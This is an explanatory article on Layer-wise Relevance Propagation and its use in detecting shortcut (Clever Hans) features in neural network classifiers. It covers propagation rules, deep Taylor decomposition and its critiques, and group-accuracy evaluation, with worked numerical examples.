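# Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for finding and removing Clever Hans behaviour in neural networks

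## Clever Hans predictors and why test accuracy misses them

Bach and colleagues introduced Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) in 2015 to explain individual predictions of a neural network. LRP divides the network's score for an answer, say "horse", among the parts of the input, such as the pixels of a photograph, to show where the score came from. Its best-known use is to catch models that reach the right answer for a wrong reason, such as a classifier that recognised horse photographs by a source tag in the corner. Researchers call such a model a Clever Hans predictor, after a real horse.

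### The horse

Hans was a horse owned by Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher who exhibited him in Germany in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out answers to questions about arithmetic, spelling, the calendar and music. A commission of thirteen people investigated in 1904 and found no trickery, and von Osten sincerely believed in the horse's abilities. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then worked out what Hans was doing.

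The experiments in Pfungst, in *Clever Hans*, are simple and still worth knowing. Pfungst held up cards with numbers on them. When the questioner knew the number, Hans tapped it correctly in 98% of 42 tests; when nobody present knew it, he was right in 8% of 49. Large blinders gave the same pattern. Hans answered 89% of questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. The cue turned out to be a movement of the head. People bent forward slightly after asking a question, which started the tapping, and gave a tiny upward jerk when the count reached the right number, which stopped it. They had no idea they were doing it. (Later retellings often put the cue in the questioner's face, but a questioner could turn his back on Hans and still get correct answers.)

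Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. He asked for 13 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4 and got 14 in the same way. Unlike the public demonstrations, his experiments included conditions in which the cue did not match the correct answer, and he produced the cue himself to see whether Hans's answer followed it. Work on neural networks uses both methods. In an intervention test, an experimenter adds, removes or changes a suspected cue in the input and measures the change in the output.

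### Shortcut features, and who decides what counts as one

Psychologists named this kind of error after the horse. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) applied the name to machine-learning models whose strategies they had examined with LRP. The phenomenon already had other names. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) list "dataset bias" and "the tank legend" among them, and treat them all as cases of shortcut learning.

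A shortcut feature predicts the label in the available data but is not a valid basis for the task. A Clever Hans predictor is a model that scores well because it relies on a shortcut feature. A dataset can contain a shortcut feature that a particular model ignores. Geirhos and colleagues describe a medical model that did rely on one. It detected pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example by a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict the diagnosis because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others.

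People have to decide which features are a valid basis for a task, because no calculation can determine this. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) formally defines a correlation as spurious if it links the label to a feature outside the task's set of relevant features, and the definition takes that set as given. Suppose the task is to sort photographs into landbirds and waterbirds. A lake in the background is a spurious cue if the aim is to classify birds by their own characteristics, but if the aim is to classify them by habitat, the lake is the relevant feature and beak shape is spurious. The photographs and labels could be identical in both cases.

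An attribution method, which scores how much each input feature contributed to a prediction, can therefore show that a model used the lake, but someone who knows the task has to decide whether using it was wrong. Agreement with human habits is not always the right standard for that decision. Geirhos and colleagues point out that in medicine one may want a model that improves on human judgement, so a cue that no doctor uses might be a shortcut or a discovery.

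The word "bias" makes this harder to discuss, because people use it for at least three situations:

- A dataset artifact is a trace of how somebody collected or processed the data, such as a source tag or the hospital's token. It tells nothing about the subject of the image, and an experimenter can often cut it out without touching the object.
- Reliance on context means that the model uses surroundings that really do go with the object. Cows mostly stand on grass, and Lapuschkin and colleagues found a classifier that counted wooden hurdles towards "horse". Humans use context too. The trouble comes with the cow on a beach.
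- Reliance on a protected attribute means that the model uses something like gender where it should not. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied classifiers of hair colour trained on celebrity portraits, where only 1,387 of 162,770 training images showed blond men. Gender has no single place in a portrait. The objection may also be one of fairness, in which case it stands even if the correlation holds everywhere the model is used.

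All three can be shortcut features, though a remedy that suits a watermark may suit gender badly.

### Why a test set from the same source hides the problem

The usual way to check a classifier is to set aside part of the data at random, train on the rest, and measure accuracy on the part set aside. This detects a model that has memorised its training examples but not one that relies on a shortcut, because the random split puts the same shortcut into both parts.

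Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a toy dataset of stars and moons. Stars always appear in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. A network could tell them apart by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) or by position, and all three rules work equally well as long as the test images follow the same pattern. The network had learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when they moved the shapes around.

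Real data usually contain some exceptions to the pattern. Counting them means sorting the samples into groups by class label and by whether the shortcut feature is present. Two classes and one shortcut feature give four groups. The table compares two imaginary models on the landbird and waterbird task, where the groups make up 49%, 1%, 1% and 49% of the data. One model uses only the background, while the other uses only the bird and is right 95% of the time in every group.

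| Group | Share of test set | Background-only model | Bird-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 49% | 100% | 95% |
| Landbird on water | 1% | 0% | 95% |
| Waterbird on land | 1% | 0% | 95% |
| Waterbird on water | 49% | 100% | 95% |
| Overall accuracy | | 98% | 95% |
| Average group accuracy | | 50% | 95% |
| Worst group accuracy | | 0% | 95% |

Overall accuracy weights each group by its size, so the background-only model scores 0.49 × 100 + 0.01 × 0 + 0.01 × 0 + 0.49 × 100 = 98%. It would make only four mistakes in a test set of 200 images. Average group accuracy is the unweighted mean of the four group accuracies, (100 + 0 + 0 + 100) / 4 = 50%, the same as random guessing. Worst group accuracy is the lowest of the four, here 0%. Anyone choosing between these models by overall accuracy would pick the background-only model, even though it uses no information about the bird.

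The group sizes come from *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026), which trained networks on several datasets with this split. One dataset, Squares, consists of artificial images in which the brightness of a small square determines the class and the background brightness is the shortcut feature. The trained network reached 97.5% overall accuracy on its validation set, the held-out data used for choosing a model, but its average group accuracy there was 49.7% and its worst group accuracy was 0%. On a separate test set with groups of equal size, overall accuracy dropped to 51.1%. These results are almost exactly what the imaginary background-only model would score.

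Less extreme cases are also common. Sagawa and colleagues created the Waterbirds dataset by pasting photographs of birds onto land and water backgrounds. A network with standard training reached 97.3% accuracy overall but only 60.0% in its worst group. On a hair colour task, accuracy was 94.8% overall and 41.1% in the worst group. These results are from 2019, and current models may perform differently.

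Checking training accuracy by group would not have helped, because the Squares network classified every training image correctly, including the few that broke the pattern. Each small group had only eight of these images, and a large network can memorise that many while using the background for everything else. Sagawa and colleagues also found training accuracy of at least 99.9% even in the worst group.

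Group accuracies on fresh data expose the problem, but only if someone already suspects the shortcut feature and has labelled which images contain it.

### Why networks take the easy cue

A network trained on the birds often relies on the background, although it could in principle learn beaks and feet. The usual explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency to learn the easiest predictive cue.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which several features each predicted the label perfectly but differed in difficulty, measured by the number of straight pieces needed to form a boundary between the classes. The easy feature needed one piece and the others needed four. After training, they replaced the easy feature's values with values unrelated to the label, and the network's performance fell to chance. When they did the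 same to all the difficult features instead, performance did not change, which showed that the network had ignored them. In other synthetic data, the network still preferred the easy feature when it was less reliable than the others, which lowered its accuracy even on ordinary test data.

Those datasets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the effect is this strong elsewhere. Delzer and Bender's results are consistent with that conjecture. Their network relied almost entirely on the shortcut when it was background brightness. Average group accuracy on test data was 72.7% when the shortcut was gender, which a network has to infer from beards, chins, hairstyles and makeup, compared with 51.1% for Squares.

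Would more data help? Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the data. A rule has a fixed cost, the number of bits needed to write it down, plus a cost for every example it predicts badly. Up to a constant that is the same for every rule, the total for N examples is

total cost = cost of the rule + N × excess cost per example.

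In an invented example, the background rule takes 100 bits to state and has an excess of 0.10 bits per example, while the bird rule takes 1,000 bits and has an excess of 0.01. The bird rule takes 900 more bits to state but saves 0.09 bits per example, so it gives the shorter total description after 10,000 examples. With fewer examples, the background shortcut gives the shorter one. In experiments with coloured handwritten digits, Marty and colleagues found that networks changed features along the path this account predicts.

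On this account, a network given still more data may move on from the valid feature to complicated cues specific to the places where the data came from, because these predict slightly better. If the shortcut has no exceptions in the data, it makes no extra errors, so adding more such examples will never favour the valid rule. This fits what Geirhos and colleagues observed, that shortcuts do not disappear when datasets grow by orders of magnitude.

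### What a network computes and what an attribution method returns

To follow how LRP finds such cues, a reader needs a little vocabulary. A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron receives numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation. Training consists of adjusting the weights and constants. In symbols, the activation of neuron j is

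a_j = ρ(Σ_i a_i w_ij + b_j),

where a_i is the activation of neuron i in the layer before, w_ij is the weight between the two neurons, b_j is the constant and ρ is the function. (The constant also goes by the name "bias", which has nothing to do with the biases above.) The most common choice for ρ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. With incoming activations of 3 and 1, weights of 2 and −1 and no constant, the sum is 5 and the ReLU returns 5. If the second activation were 8, the sum would be −2 and the ReLU would return 0.

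The last layer produces one output score, or logit, per class. These scores can be any number, and a final step turns them into probabilities. An attribution method takes one input and one output score and returns a number for every input feature. For an image, these numbers form a heatmap, a picture of the same shape that shows where the values are high or low.

What the numbers mean depends on the question behind them. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, separate "what makes this image a car?" from "what makes this image more/less a car?" LRP addresses the first, and the method called sensitivity analysis addresses the second, by measuring how steeply the score changes when a pixel changes. Suppose a horse classifier computes

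score = 2 × (horse shape) + 5 × (source tag),

and an image has a horse shape of 3 and no tag, so the score is 6. The shape contributed all 6 points and the tag contributed 0. But the score is more sensitive to the tag, since a unit of tag would add 5 and a unit of shape only 2. If somebody adds a tag of strength 1, the score becomes 11, of which the shape contributes 6 and the tag 5.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) illustrates the difference with a photograph of a rooster partly hidden by yellow flowers. The sensitivity analysis heatmap marks the flowers, even though they aren't evidence of a rooster, because changing those pixels could bring more of the rooster into view and raise the score.

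Measuring contribution is usually the more direct way to look for shortcuts, but it can miss them, as the tag example shows. In the image without a tag, the tag contributes nothing, so a heatmap of contributions looks normal even though the classifier would respond strongly to a tag if one were present. Delzer and Bender point out that a few reasonable LRP heatmaps do not rule out a shortcut, because not every input contains the shortcut feature.

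In the toy classifier, the formula showed each contribution directly. A network with many layers has no such formula. Requiring the contributions to add up to the score does not determine how to divide it, since assigning the entire score to one arbitrary pixel would also meet that requirement. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) therefore adds other requirements, including a sensible ratio of positive to negative scores and a link between a pixel's relevance and its effect on the output.

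## How LRP passes relevance backward through a network

The invented horse classifier was a linear model, so each term in its score was one input's contribution. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* presents LRP as a generalisation of this idea to nonlinear models. The number that enters each neuron in a network is a simple sum, even though the network as a whole is not. LRP therefore divides the output score among the neurons of the last hidden layer, then divides each neuron's portion among the neurons of the layer below, and continues until it reaches the input.

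### The backward pass

The procedure has five steps.

1. Run the network on the input and store every activation. This is the forward pass.
2. Choose one output score to explain, and set the relevance of that output neuron equal to the score.
3. Divide each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed to its sum.
4. For each neuron in the lower layer, add up the portions it receives from above. The total is its relevance.
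5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 one layer further down, until the portions reach the input features.

Let z_ij = a_i w_ij be the contribution of neuron i to neuron j, that is, the activation of i times the weight between them. Then

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i' z_i'j) R_j,

where R_j is the relevance of neuron j and i' runs over all the neurons that feed j. The fraction carries out step 3 and the outer sum carries out step 4. This is the basic propagation rule, LRP-0. Other rules change the fraction.

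Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, did not define LRP by this formula. They defined it by two constraints: the portions that leave a neuron must add up to its relevance, and its relevance must equal the sum of the portions that arrive. Together these give conservation. The total is the same in every layer, so the relevances of the input features add up to the score:

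f(x) = … = Σ_j R_j = Σ_i R_i = … = sum over the input features.

Montavon and colleagues compare the conservation of relevance in LRP to current in an electrical circuit. The current entering each junction equals the current leaving it, so the current entering the whole circuit also equals the current leaving it.

Bach and colleagues describe a way of dividing relevance that satisfies conservation but misleads. Suppose a linear classifier computes 4 − 1 = 3, so the second feature lowered the score. Dividing the 3 in proportion to the absolute sizes of the terms gives 2.4 and 0.6, which add up to 3 but make the second feature look like support. LRP-0 gives 4 and −1, which keeps the second feature negative. Bach and colleagues count any algorithm that meets their constraints as LRP, so the name covers a family of methods, and a heatmap is hard to interpret unless its author states the rules.

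The choice of score in step 2 matters too. The gait study starts from the score before the softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) explain why in *Not Just A Black Box*, using their own attribution method, DeepLIFT. For example, an output might squeeze the sum of two features into the range from 0 to 1. If only the first feature is present, with a value of 100, it gets a contribution of 0.5. If both have a value of 100, each gets 0.25, because the output was already at its ceiling. The first feature contributes 100 to the sum before squeezing in both cases.

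### A network worked by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, where x1 = 1 measures the object and x2 = 2 measures a source tag. It has two hidden neurons and one output:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) = 3
- h2 = ReLU(2·x1 − 0.5·x2) = 1
- f = h1 + 2·h2 = 5

The output starts with a relevance of 5. h1 contributed 3 of this and h2 contributed 2 × 1 = 2, so their relevances are 3 and 2. The table shows how LRP-0 divides each between the inputs.

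| Hidden neuron | Relevance | Portion for the object | Portion for the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 3 | (1/3) × 3 = 1 | (2/3) × 3 = 2 |
| h2 | 2 | (2/1) × 2 = 4 | (−1/1) × 2 = −2 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The object gets a relevance of 5 and the tag gets 0. The tag affects both hidden neurons, but it adds 2 points through h1 and takes away 2 through h2, so its contributions cancel.

The tag's zero relevance is correct for this image in the sense that removing the tag doesn't change the score. With x2 = 0, the hidden activations become 1 and 2, and the score is still 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. But if the object is removed and the tag stays, h1 is 2, h2 is 0 and the score is 2, all of it from the tag. The tag can therefore raise the score, which the first heatmap doesn't show. Looking at the hidden layer would help, since the +2 and −2 are still separate there. Montavon and colleagues point out that a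 propagation method can keep only the relevance that passes through a chosen neuron, which separates components that a finished heatmap mixes together.

h2 passes down portions of 4 and −2, although its own relevance is only 2. This happens whenever positive and negative contributions partly cancel, and the effect can be extreme. With contributions of 10 and −9.9, a neuron with a relevance of 1 passes down 100 and −99. Bach and colleagues call this a drawback of the basic rule and propose variants that limit it.

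### Constants and pooling layers

The example had no constants. Suppose h1 also adds 1 to its sum, so that h1 = 4 and f = 6. The constant contributes 1 of the 6 units of output, but it doesn't belong to any input.

One option is to count the constant in the denominator of the fraction. The inputs then receive 1 and 2 from h1 as before, the constant keeps the remaining 1, and the input relevances add up to 5 instead of 6. In general, Bach and colleagues show that the portions reaching the inputs of neuron j add up to

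R_j × (1 − b_j / z_j),

where b_j is the constant and z_j is the full sum including it. A negative constant has the opposite effect. If h1 subtracted 1, the score would be 4 and the input relevances would still add up to 5.

The other option is to leave the constant out of the denominator. The relevance of 4 then goes to the object and the tag in the ratio 1 to 2. The final input relevances are about 5.33 and 0.67, which add up to 6, but the tag has positive relevance only because it received part of the constant. Two programs that both implement "LRP-0" can therefore produce different heatmaps.

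Many image networks also contain max-pooling layers, which keep the largest activation in a small neighbourhood and drop the rest. Bach and colleagues give all the relevance to the largest activation, while Montavon and colleagues recommend dividing it in proportion to the activations. If a pool contains activations of 3 and 1 and has a relevance of 8, the first rule gives them 8 and 0, and the second gives them 6 and 2. When two activations are almost equal, a tiny change in the image can move all the relevance from one to the other under the first rule. The second rule avoids this jump, but it gives some relevance to activations that had no effect on the output.

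LRP needs no separate rule for the ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and otherwise outputs zero. A neuron whose output is zero contributes nothing to the layer above, so it receives no relevance.

### The basic rule equals gradient times input

The gradient of the score with respect to an input is the rate at which the score changes as that input changes. An attribution method called gradient times input multiplies this gradient by the input's value. Shrikumar and colleagues proved that LRP-0 gives exactly the same numbers in a ReLU network, provided the denominator includes the constants.

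The proof is short. For an active ReLU neuron, the denominator is the whole sum, which equals the activation a_j. The rule becomes

R_i = Σ_j (a_i w_ij / a_j) R_j.

Now let c stand for a neuron's relevance divided by its activation. Dividing both sides by a_i gives

c_i = Σ_j w_ij c_j,

where the sum runs over the active neurons. This is the chain rule, the formula that software uses to compute gradients backward through a network. At the output, c = f / f = 1, which is also the gradient of the score with respect to itself. Since both calculations start from the same number and follow the same formula, c_i is the gradient at every layer, and

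R_i = a_i × ∂f/∂a_i.

Inactive neurons cause no disagreement because their gradient and relevance are both zero. Max-pooling also causes no disagreement if all the relevance goes to the largest activation.

In the worked network, the gradient for the object is 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 and the gradient for the tag is 1 × 1 + 2 × (−0.5) = 0. Multiplying these gradients by their inputs, 1 and 2, gives 5 and 0, as before.

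The proof also resolves the concern about tiny denominators. Under LRP-0, a neuron with a tiny activation has a correspondingly tiny relevance unless its gradient is huge, so the small numbers cancel in the division. Computing gradient times input directly avoids the unstable division.

The result depends on the ReLU. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) covers other activation functions and proves that LRP follows a modified chain rule, in which the ratio of a function's output to its input replaces its gradient. For an active ReLU, both are 1. For the hyperbolic tangent, which levels off at 1 as its input grows, they can differ widely. At an input of 2, the gradient is about 0.07 and the ratio is about 0.48.

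LRP-0 also inherits a weakness of gradients. Shrikumar and colleagues observe that a ReLU with an output of zero can still carry information, because some input may have switched it off. Suppose the tag in the worked network has a strength of 6, which switches h2 off and makes both h1 and the score 7. LRP-0 assigns 6 to the tag and 1 to the object, but removing the tag would lower the score by only 2, to 5. The tag added 6 points through h1 and removed 4 through h2, and the heatmap omits that reduction because an inactive neuron has no relevance to pass on.

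In an ordinary ReLU classifier, LRP-0 provides no information beyond what a gradient provides. Any additional information has to come from LRP's other rules, such as those that treat positive and negative contributions differently.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

Bach and colleagues chose those other rules largely by judgement. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015, published in a journal in 2017), Montavon, Bach and colleagues tried to derive some of them from the Taylor expansion, a standard mathematical tool.

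A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a chosen point x̃ by a straight-line formula:

f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σ_i (∂f/∂x_i at x̃) × (x_i − x̃_i).

If x̃ is a root point, meaning that f(x̃) = 0, the first term is zero. The score is then approximately a sum with one term per input, and each term can serve as that input's relevance. Montavon and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical classifier that detects buildings. For a photograph of a building, a good root point would be the same photograph with the building blurred. The two images would differ only at the building, so the trees and sky would receive no relevance.

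A root point, where the function is zero, is hard to find for a whole network. The search is slow and may fail, and Bach and colleagues warn that it can end at an image that looks the same as the original, which makes the heatmap uninformative. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore applies the expansion to one neuron at a time. It assumes that a neuron's relevance equals its activation times a positive constant. As a function of the neuron's inputs, the relevance then has the same form as the neuron itself, with rescaled weights. The method expands this function around a root point. Because the function is linear where the neuron is active, the terms add up exactly to the neuron's relevance. Montavon and colleagues argue in the 2017 tutorial that the relevances one layer down also have roughly the assumed form, so the procedure can continue.

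The root point determines the propagation rule. The neuron h2 computes 2·x1 − 0.5·x2, which is 1 at the inputs (1, 2). The table shows how three root points divide that 1 between x1 and x2.

| Root point | How to find it | Object | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Set every input to zero | 2 | −1 |
| (0.53, 2.12) | Go to the nearest point where the sum is zero | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| (0.5, 2) | Lower only the inputs with positive weights | 1 | 0 |

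The first row is LRP-0. The second leads to a rule that divides relevance by the squares of the weights, and the third leads to the z⁺-rule, which counts positive contributions only:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij⁺ / Σ_i' z_i'j⁺) R_j.

Montavon and colleagues choose the root point according to the values the inputs can take. For hidden layers, whose activations are never negative, they use the z⁺-rule. They use the squared-weight rule for inputs that can be any real number and a third rule for pixels, whose values are bounded. For networks with one hidden layer and no positive biases, they prove that all three rules conserve relevance and never produce negative relevance. They acknowledge that ruling out negative relevance assumes that no pixel counts against the prediction.

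"Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition" tested its rules on images of two handwritten digits, using a network trained to output 100 if the image contained a digit from 0 to 3 and 0 otherwise. The other digit was a distractor. All the methods compared put most of the relevance on the digit from 0 to 3, but sensitivity analysis also put a considerable amount on the empty border. A Taylor expansion of the whole network around a nearby root lost a large fraction of the total relevance, while the deep Taylor rules kept all of it.

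The z⁺-rule can also give steadier heatmaps than the gradient. The tutorial by Montavon and colleagues uses a small ReLU network that returns the larger of two inputs. At (3, 2.9), gradient times input gives relevances of 3 and 0. At (2.9, 3), it gives 0 and 3, although the inputs have barely changed. Applying the z⁺-rule to the same network gives 1.55 and 1.45 at the first point and 1.45 and 1.55 at the second. It is less clear whether these smoother relevances are more accurate, since the network's output at (3, 2.9) depends only on the first input.

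### Does the derivation justify the rules?

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, argue that the derivation constrains the result much less than is commonly believed. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space consists of many regions and the score follows a single linear formula within each one. A first-order expansion is reliable only if the root point lies in the same region as the input, because the gradient may be quite different elsewhere. Sixt and Landgraf prove that expanding layer by layer does not enlarge the permitted region.

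If the root point stays fixed while the input moves slightly within a region, deep Taylor decomposition reduces to the gradient multiplied by the distance from the root, which is again gradient times input when the root is zero. If the root point moves with the input, an extra term appears that depends on how it moves. The theory doesn't restrict this movement, so a suitable choice of root points could justify any heatmap.

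All three root points for h2 consist of non-negative numbers, so all are possible values for hidden activations. The range of permitted inputs therefore does not determine which one to use, yet the tag's portion is −1, 0.06 or 0 depending on the choice.

Sixt and Landgraf also checked whether the rules in use choose valid root points. They built a network with three layers of ten neurons and random weights, and compared the gradient at 1,000 inputs with the gradient at the corresponding root points. Every root should have had the same gradient as its input, but none of the four rules they tested achieved this. For one rule, only 38.7% of the roots did, and 13.85% of them gave the same network output as the original input, so those roots could not explain that output. A tiny, untrained network is enough for a counterexample, and Sixt and Landgraf expect larger networks to do worse because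 they have many more regions.

The developers had already conceded part of this. Montavon and colleagues wrote in 2015 that nobody can list every property a meaningful heatmap should have, and that the rest have to come from the choice of algorithm. Bach and colleagues had defined LRP without any Taylor expansion, so the algorithm doesn't depend on that derivation. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, which studies should report. That is a reasonable defence of using LRP, but it doesn't restore the stronger claim that the mathematics makes the heatmaps trustworthy. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, a web page from Fraunhofer HHI, the Berlin institute where part of the team worked, still cites Taylor decomposition as the method's theoretical justification.

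If a theory permits absurd heatmaps, support for a rule has to come from tests of that rule's heatmaps. The z⁺-rule does not necessarily produce absurd heatmaps just because the theory permits them.

### Reading a signed heatmap

Positive relevance marks evidence for the class whose score the analyst chose to explain, and negative relevance marks evidence against it. For colour images, analysts usually add the relevances of a pixel's red, green and blue values. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* describes a common colour scheme, with red for positive values, blue for negative values and a scale from −1 to 1 centred on zero. The colours are a convention, and Bach and colleagues used a scheme in which green stands for zero.

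To fit this scale, software often divides the values by the largest absolute value in the image. The strongest pixel then has full colour whether its relevance was 5 or 0.05, so colours can't be compared between images. Bach and colleagues note that if an image contains no real evidence for any class, this scaling can make noise look important. Dividing by the maximum over a set of images avoids the problem.

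A pixel near zero may have had no influence, or its contributions may have cancelled, as the tag's did.

A heatmap also shows relevance for only one class. *What is relevant in a text document?* applies LRP to text classifiers and redistributes each class's score separately, so a word can count for one topic and against another. Suppose the example network has a second output for another class, g = h1 − h2 = 2. The forward pass is the same, but the hidden relevances are 3 and −1, and LRP-0 assigns −1 to the object and 3 to the tag.

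| | Score | Object | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First class, f | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Second class, g | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Difference, f − g | 3 | 6 | −3 |

The network predicts the first class because 5 is larger than 2. The tag has no relevance for the winning score but a relevance of −3 for the lead, and removing it would widen the lead from 3 to 6. Conversely, a tag that adds 2 points to every class would have a relevance of 2 in each heatmap but would not affect which class wins. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) makes the related criticism that LRP can credit the wrong regions because it considers only the target class.

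Some rules respond less to a change of class than LRP-0 does. Sixt and Landgraf trained a network to answer questions about pictures of simple objects, reaching 93.47% accuracy. They compared 1,000 z⁺-rule heatmaps for the right answer with heatmaps for a wrong answer of the same type. There was no visible difference between the two sets, although changing the question moved the relevance to other objects. Arras and colleagues had earlier found that the rule highlights the right objects in this task. They had suggested that insensitivity to the later layers might matter mainly in very deep networks, but Sixt and Landgraf used the same kind of network as they had.

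Sixt and Landgraf report a partial remedy from Kohlbrenner and colleagues, who used the z⁺-rule in the convolutional layers, which process small patches of the image, and LRP-0 in the fully connected layers near the output. Assigning different rules to different layers is called a composite, and with this one the heatmap did change with the class. But the change is coarse. If the last convolutional layer divides the image into an 8 by 8 grid, choosing another class can only strengthen or weaken the relevance of whole cells, and the pattern inside each cell stays fixed.

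## Choosing propagation rules for a given network

An analyst has to choose a propagation rule for every layer, and at least seven are in common use besides LRP-0. The composite that made heatmaps respond to a change of class in Sixt and Landgraf's test combined two rules. The rules differ only in the fraction that divides a neuron's relevance, so the same notation works for all of them. As before, z_ij = a_i w_ij is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j, and z_j is the total input to j. A superscript + replaces negative contributions with zero, and a superscript − replaces positive ones with zero.

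### Rules for the hidden layers

The ε-rule adds a small number to the denominator:

R_i = Σ_j z_ij / (z_j + ε × sign(z_j)) × R_j.

The LRP-ε rule adds ε to the denominator, with the same sign as the sum of the neuron's contributions. This prevents division by zero and weakens neurons whose contributions nearly cancel, but it also loses some relevance. With ε = 1 and no bias terms, a neuron with a sum of 3 passes on three quarters of its relevance, while a neuron with a sum of 1 passes on half. A suitable ε therefore depends on how large the sums in a layer usually are, and a value copied from another network may have little effect or erase most of the heatmap.

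The γ-rule gives positive contributions extra weight:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij + γ z_ij⁺) / Σ_i' (z_i'j + γ z_i'j⁺) × R_j.

LRP-γ is the same as LRP-0 when γ = 0, and negative contributions count for less as γ grows. This reduces the very large relevance values that LRP-0 produces when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. For example, if a neuron has a relevance of 1 and receives contributions of 10 and −9.9, LRP-0 assigns its inputs relevances of 100 and −99. With γ = 1, the contributions count as 20 and −9.9, and the inputs receive about 1.98 and −0.98. However, the heatmap then understates evidence against the class.

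This formula assumes that z_j is positive, as it is for any active ReLU neuron without a positive bias. Many newer networks use smoother activation functions that also let some negative sums through. If the contributions are 2 and −3 and γ is 0.5, the denominator is 3 − 3 = 0. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) gives a general version that strengthens whichever contributions have the same sign as the sum. In this example, the contributions become 2 and −4.5, so the denominator is −2.5.

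The αβ-rule divides positive and negative contributions separately:

The LRP-αβ rule computes the relevance of neuron i from the relevance R_j of the neurons in the next layer as R_i = Σ_j (α z_ij⁺ / Σ_i' z_i'j⁺ − β z_ij⁻ / Σ_i' z_i'j⁻) × R_j, with α − β = 1 and β ≥ 0. Here z_ij⁺ and z_ij⁻ are the positive and negative parts of neuron i's contribution to neuron j, and α and β set how heavily each part is weighted.

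Papers write the αβ-rule in several ways. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Nyiri and Gibaru, 2025) uses a plus sign before β and requires α + β = 1, so the setting called α = 2, β = 1 here is α = 2, β = −1 in that paper. Other papers give only β, in which case α is 1 + β.

The αβ-rule fixes the ratio of positive to negative relevance. With α = 2 and β = 1, a neuron with a relevance of 1 passes down 2 and −1, regardless of the size of its negative contributions. If it has no negative contributions, the fraction for them is 0/0. Replacing that fraction with zero would double the neuron's relevance, so a program needs a special case for such neurons. Montavon and colleagues report that α = 2, β = 1 worked well on the image network CaffeNet, and that α = 1, β = 0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. They recommend α = 2, β = 1 when heatmaps are too diffuse or when the analyst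 needs negative relevance.

Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z⁺-rule, which can also be derived from deep Taylor decomposition. It cannot produce the very large positive and negative relevance values that LRP-0 can, but it also cannot show evidence against a class if it starts from positive relevance.

### Rules for the input layer

The first layer needs a different rule because its inputs are raw data. A black pixel may have the value 0, and every rule above would then give it a relevance of 0, even if its darkness helped the network recognise the object. Three rules avoid this.

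- The w²-rule is the squared-weight rule from deep Taylor decomposition, with the fraction w_ij² / Σ_i' w_i'j².
- The flat rule divides relevance equally among a neuron's inputs, 1/n each for n inputs.
- The bounded-input rule is for pixels whose values lie between a minimum l_i and a maximum h_i. It replaces z_ij in the fraction with z_ij − l_i w_ij⁺ − h_i w_ij⁻, which compares each pixel with the value that would have helped the neuron least.

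The w²-rule and the flat rule ignore the input's values when they divide a neuron's relevance. Their heatmaps show which regions the network used but cannot distinguish pixels within the patch that one neuron covers. In the first layer of an image network, this patch is often only a few pixels wide, so the heatmap loses little detail. In a fully connected first layer, however, the flat rule would spread relevance over the entire image.

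### The rules on one network

The table shows each rule applied to the last step of the worked network, where h1 has relevance 3 and h2 has relevance 2. The object contributes 1 to h1 and 2 to h2, and the source tag contributes 2 to h1 and −1 to h2. For the bounded-input rule, both inputs can range from 0 to 4. Since h1 has no negative contributions, the αβ row uses α = 1, β = 0 for h1.

| Rule | Object | Tag | Total |
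|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| ε-rule, ε = 1 | 2.75 | 0.5 | 3.25 |
| γ-rule, γ = 1 | 3.67 | 1.33 | 5 |
| αβ-rule, α = 2, β = 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| z⁺-rule | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| w²-rule | 3.38 | 1.62 | 5 |
| Flat rule | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
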